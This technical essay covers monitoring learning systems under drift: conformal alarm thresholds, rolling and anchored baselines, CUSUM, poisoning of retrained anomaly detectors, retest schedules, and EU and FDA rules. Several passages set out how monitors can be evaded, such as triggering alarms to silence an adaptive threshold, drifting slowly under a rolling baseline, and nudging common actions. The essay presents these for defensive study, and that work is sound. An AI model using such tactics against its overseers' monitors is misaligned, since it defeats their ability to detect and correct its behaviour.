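Drift breaks exchangeability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage. Let $Z$ be the sequence of $n$ old data points followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new point and the $i$-th old point swapped. If the old points have weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, then

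$$\text{lost coverage}\le\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

The swap changes two entries, so for independent data $\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two points. If each point is a user and their recommendation, and the mix of users doesn't change, that distance is the average drift between the two rounds.

Suppose the policy moves by 0.02 every 100 rounds, or 0.0002 per round, and the engineer calibrates on the last 1,000 rounds with equal weights. The bound on lost coverage is 0.2, so an alarm rate of 10% could rise to 30%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends giving recent rounds more weight because they are more like the present. If weights shrink by a factor of $\rho$ for each round back in time, and the data drift by at most $\varepsilon$ per round, Barber and colleagues'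 bound becomes $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.99$ this is 0.04, so the alarm rate could rise to at most 14%.

Giving older rounds less weight reduces the effective amount of calibration data. With $\rho=0.99$, the weights of all past rounds add up to slightly less than 99. The method reserves a weight of 1 for the new round and conservatively treats its value as infinite. That weight is slightly more than 1% of the total, so a monitor with a target alarm rate of 1% gets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. A low false-alarm rate therefore requires weights that fade more slowly, which keeps more outdated behaviour in the calibration data.

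If a sudden change, such as a new release, happened $k$ rounds ago, the bound is $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.99$, it is 0.37 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested the method with a coverage target of 90%. In a simulation where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed steadily over 2,000 data points, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8% of outcomes, and weighting raised this to 88.8%. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the prediction model, coverage was 90.7% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones. On Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, ordinary coverage was 85.2% and weighted coverage was 89.0%. Shuffling the data raised ordinary coverage to 89.9%, which confirms that changes over time had caused the loss.

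The simplified bounds don't strictly apply to a learning recommender, because each of its choices affects later ones, so the data are not independent. The general bound still holds, but its distances are harder to calculate. The guarantee covers only false alarms and gives no minimum for how many attacks the monitor detects.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Instead of limiting the drift, an engineer can adjust the threshold whenever the alarm sounds too often or too rarely. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with one line of arithmetic. If $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the threshold in round $t$, then

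$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. An alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ and so raises the threshold, and every quiet round lowers the threshold a little.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, no alarm can sound, and $\alpha_t$ has to rise again. The opposite happens above 1, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates then gives

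$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

For $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.005$ (the step size Gibbs and Candès use), the right-hand side is 0.04 after 5,000 rounds. The bound is uninformative before about round 200.

This works well for prediction intervals. When Gibbs and Candès forecast share-price volatility, intervals with a fixed $\alpha$ lost coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90%.

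The method has a serious flaw as an attack alarm because its long-run alarm rate is 1% even during a permanent attack, so the number of alarms no longer indicates whether anything is wrong. With the settings above, each alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by about 0.005. Three alarms in a row take it from 0.01 to below 0, and the monitor then can't sound an alarm for at least 97 rounds. An attacker could set off three alarms on purpose and attack during the silence. An engineer who uses an adaptive threshold should therefore also watch the threshold, because a sustained rise means behaviour has changed.

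A monitor can also meet its long-run target even if it is far too sensitive for half the run and raises no alarms for the other half. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses this with bounds on short-term coverage that don't require knowing the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors so that the intervals adjust sooner, and it keeps the long-run guarantee because it doesn't change the update of $\alpha_t$.

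Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that holding a monitor's average alarm rate very close to its target makes the monitor worse when nothing is changing. With exactly the right threshold and a target rate of 1%, a monitor gives about 50 alarms in 5,000 rounds, but chance alone varies the count by about 7 either way. Keeping the count closer to 50 requires moving the threshold away from the right value. Gui and colleagues consider rules that keep the average alarm rate over $T$ rounds within a constant multiple of $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on any data. For $\beta$ up to ½, a monitor can satisfy the rule and still learn the right threshold as fast as ordinary conformal prediction does. Above ½, its total error on stable data must grow at least as fast as $T^\beta$. The constant-step method has $\beta=1$, so its threshold never stops fluctuating.

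### Fixed and rolling baselines

A monitor can also compare whole policies. If its baseline is fixed, such as the policy from round 1,000, it will eventually flag learning as an attack. In the earlier example of an exponential-weights learner, a monitor with a baseline from the first round would have measured a change of 0.79 after 1,000 rounds, simply because the learner had found the best film.

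A monitor with a rolling baseline compares the current policy with the one from the previous window. Liu and colleagues similarly compare an agent's behaviour in adjacent training epochs to detect changes in its environment. Their method targets sudden changes and is well suited to detecting them, but a rolling comparison can miss gradual change entirely.

Suppose the alarm sounds when the policy moves by more than 0.05 in a 100-round window, and the engineer resets the baseline after each window. A recommender starts by always showing one user film A. In each window, 0.05 of the probability moves from film A to film B. Every comparison gives exactly 0.05, so the alarm never sounds. After 20 windows, or 2,000 rounds, the recommender always shows film B, and the policy has moved by 1, the largest possible distance.

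A lower threshold only slows this down. At 0.01 per window, the complete change takes 100 windows. Sampling error may also prevent an outsider who has to estimate the policy by counting choices from setting the threshold that low.

### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Security researchers have studied this weakness in *anomaly detectors*, which learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm for anything too different. Because normal data change over time, engineers regularly retrain these detectors. An attacker can add data that are slightly unusual but don't raise an alarm, wait until retraining makes them count as normal, and then add data that are a little more unusual.

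Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, work out how much effort this takes for a simple detector. It averages its training data to find a centre and raises an alarm for any point more than a distance $r$ from it. The attacker's best move is always to add a point right at the edge, in the direction of the planned attack. If the detector starts with $n$ points and never forgets any, then $i$ added points move the centre by at most

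$$r\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac in\Big).$$

If the detector keeps a constant memory of $n$ points, $i$ attack points move its centre by $r\,i/n$. With $n=1{,}000$, moving the centre by $3r$ takes at least 19,000 points against a detector that never forgets, and 3,000 against one with constant memory. The first detector updates as a running average, and the second uses a constant step size. As with recommenders, the learner that can follow real change is easier to steer.

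For short distances, however, unlimited memory hardly helps. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of attack on a web server, and the farthest was only $0.18r$ outside the boundary. Moving the centre that far takes about 197 points with unlimited memory and 180 with constant memory.

Ordinary traffic gives better protection because it keeps pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the new data and the detector accepts all the ordinary data, the expected displacement never exceeds $r\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long the attack lasts. The 20 attacks needed between about 5% and 15% of all traffic to succeed. One attack was predicted to need at least 15.2%, and in a simulation it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Even 5% may be hard to supply on a busy website, but a recommender's rarely used contexts could have so little ordinary traffic that an attacker could easily supply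 most of the total.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector normally missed 4% of the denial-of-service attacks they tested. When they added erratic traffic during the training week, increasing the volume on the affected links by 10%, it missed 24%. In a slower "Boiling Frog" version, they increased the traffic by only 5% from week to week, and after three weeks an attack had a 50% chance of going undetected.

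Some detectors are harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison a neural network that monitors an industrial plant's sensors. The attacker knew everything about the detector but could change only the sensor readings, which the plant's controller also saw. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. Poisoning worked for a few types of attack on artificial data, but it failed for all ten relevant attacks in a widely used dataset from a water-treatment plant. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) then reported successful poisoning of the same general kind of detector, which also accepted only data that raised no alarm. So filtering out data that raises an alarm isn't a reliable defence. Like the threshold of 0.05 in the recommender example, it limits the size of each step but not the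 number of steps.

### Anchors, running totals and logs

The simplest remedy is to keep the rolling baseline and add an *anchor*, a saved policy that the engineer has examined. Comparing the current policy with the rolling baseline detects sudden changes, and comparing it with the anchor limits how much total change can go unnoticed. If the anchor's alarm is set to go off above 0.3, the recommender that moves by 0.05 per window triggers it in the seventh window. The engineer then examines the change and either restores the anchor or makes the new policy the anchor. Moving the anchor automatically would turn it into another rolling baseline.

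Kloft and Laskov propose keeping some ordinary requests out of training and counting how many of them the updated detector would reject. As poisoning moves the detector's centre away, more of these requests fall outside its boundary. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit (0.5% in their experiments), the system stops learning and reloads a safe state. The requests must be trustworthy, and they must also be recent, because ordinary change will make the detector reject old ones too.

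A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up small changes that are individually unremarkable. If $d_t$ is the change in window $t$ and $k$ is the amount the engineer expects to tolerate, the test calculates

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-k)$$

and sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. With $k=0.03$ and $h=0.1$, a policy that moves by 0.05 per window adds 0.02 each time and sets off the alarm in the sixth window. One that moves by 0.02 never does, though over 50 windows it could change completely, so the test doesn't replace the anchor. It also gives false alarms for learners with high churn, whose policies move back and forth without getting anywhere. For these, the engineer should add up a quantity with a sign, such as the change in the probability of a particular action, so that opposite movements cancel.

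None of these tests shows whether a change came from learning. An engineer with a log of every update can find out by repeating the updates on a copy of the anchor and comparing the result with the policy in use. If the policy in use is 0.12 from the anchor, the copy is 0.11 from it, and the two are 0.01 apart, the logged updates explain nearly all of the change. A large distance between the copy and the policy in use would suggest altered weights, hidden notes or a fault. The copy needs to run on the same software, because rounding differences can also change a policy.

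Repeating the updates doesn't expose false feedback, because the log contains it and the copy learns from it too. To look for false feedback, the engineer can repeat the updates while leaving out the data from one source at a time. If removing 1% of users eliminates most of the change, the feedback from those users is worth checking.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but gives an attack more time. For a policy that changes once, from a known distribution to another known distribution, standard theory puts numbers on the trade-off. In the best-known version of CUSUM, each observed action adds the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With a limit of $h$, false alarms are on average at least $e^h$ rounds apart. After the change, the sum grows by the KL divergence from the new policy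 to the old one in an average round, so

$$\text{detection delay}\approx\frac{h}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})}.$$

Suppose the probability of one of two actions rises from 0.475 to 0.525, a drift of 0.05 with a KL divergence of 0.005. For at most one false alarm per 10,000 rounds, $h$ is 9.2 and the delay is about 1,840 rounds. Allowing only one per 100,000 rounds adds about 460 rounds, or 25%. The size of the change affects the delay more. At the original false-alarm rate, a change half as large has a quarter of the KL divergence and takes about 7,400 rounds to detect.

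Detection delay depends on the kind of change as much as on its size. If the drift of 0.05 consists of an action the old policy never took, a monitor can detect it the first time the action appears, after 20 rounds on average. An attacker who wants to avoid detection should therefore make common actions slightly more common. The engineer doesn't know the new policy in advance, and the old one keeps changing, so delays in practice will be longer than the formula gives.

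### Security tests and certificates

The result of a security test also applies only to the version tested. If a set of altered inputs made the recommender at round 1,000 show the attacker's film in 2% of trials, and the average drift at those inputs has been 0.03, the rate is now at most 5%. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee for all inputs within some range, for example that no alteration below a given size raises the probability of a harmful action above 2%. To extend it to a later policy, the developer must add the worst-case drift over the whole range. For a greedy policy, that drift may be 1 after any update, so the certificate still holds only if the scores have shifted by less than half the smallest margin.

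Repeating the old test isn't enough if the learner has trained on the test's contents. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier research on evading intrusion detectors assumed a static defender. They let attacker and defender adapt in turn, and the defender raised its accuracy by 30% in two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each. In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) trained several attackers to use strategies that differed from one another. In one experiment, four of them attacked in turn, and the defender retrained after each attack.

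| Attacker | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy on mixed traffic | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 84% | 98% |
| 2 | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| 3 | 7% | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 4% | 45% | 92% |

Across the experiments, accuracy after an attack averaged 35%, compared with about 68% in the earlier work. The decline is smaller on mixed traffic, which includes harmless and unaltered packets, so the average overstates how badly the detector would do in ordinary use. Still, a tester who measured accuracy only after retraining would have found a good detector every time, even though the next attacker then defeated it. A retest should therefore include new attacks trained against the current version.

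### When to retest

The bound on drift gives a simple rule for when a test result expires. Suppose a developer requires an attack's success rate to stay below 5%. In 1,000 trials, the attack succeeds 20 times, and after allowing for sampling error the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. The remaining 0.02 is the *drift allowance*, and the result holds until the policy at the tested inputs has moved that far:

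$$\text{retest before}\quad D_\tau(t)\;>\;\text{required limit}-\text{upper estimate from the test}.$$

Suppose a test is valid until the policy has moved by 0.02. If the policy moves that far every 100 rounds, the developer has to retest every 100 rounds. If the drift over the $\tau$ rounds after round $t$ is at most $\tau/t$, as for a running average in the worst case, a test from round $t$ can be relied on for $0.02t$ rounds. That is 20 rounds at round 1,000 and 100 at round 5,000, so the developer needs about 80 tests from round 1,000 to round 5,000. If the bound is $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ instead, a test from round 5,000 can be relied on for only two rounds.

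Theoretical bounds are thus too loose to set a practical retesting schedule for most learners, so measuring the drift is better. After each update, the developer can run the tested version and the current one on the same saved inputs, compare their probabilities, and retest when the distance reaches 0.02. Each comparison has to use the tested version, since comparing each version with the previous one would repeat the mistake of the rolling baseline. This check takes much less work than a full test because it doesn't involve training new attackers.

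If a harmful outcome depends on 20 actions in a row, the allowance applies to the whole run, so the worst-case drift per action has to stay below about 0.001 to keep the distance between runs below 0.02. A learner with high churn can exceed that in one update. DoubleDQN changes its preferred action in about 9% of states per update, so it would need a new test after every update even for single actions, and its developer would have to serve a frozen copy and test each release.

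### Rules for systems that keep learning

Lawmakers have dealt with the same problem by letting developers describe future changes in advance. The EU AI Act (2024) requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a *high-risk* system, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit and medical care. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and both the first assessment and the technical documentation covered them. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, guard against data poisoning, and limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

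In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a similar power over medical devices in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make the changes it describes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects.

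Neither set of rules specifies how far a policy may drift. A manufacturer could set a drift allowance by committing to keep a learning device within 0.02 of the assessed version on a fixed set of patient records, and to stop updates if it goes further. A regulator could easily check this. But the commitment would protect only patients who resemble those in the records, and the measured average might hardly change if the policy began treating a rare group differently.
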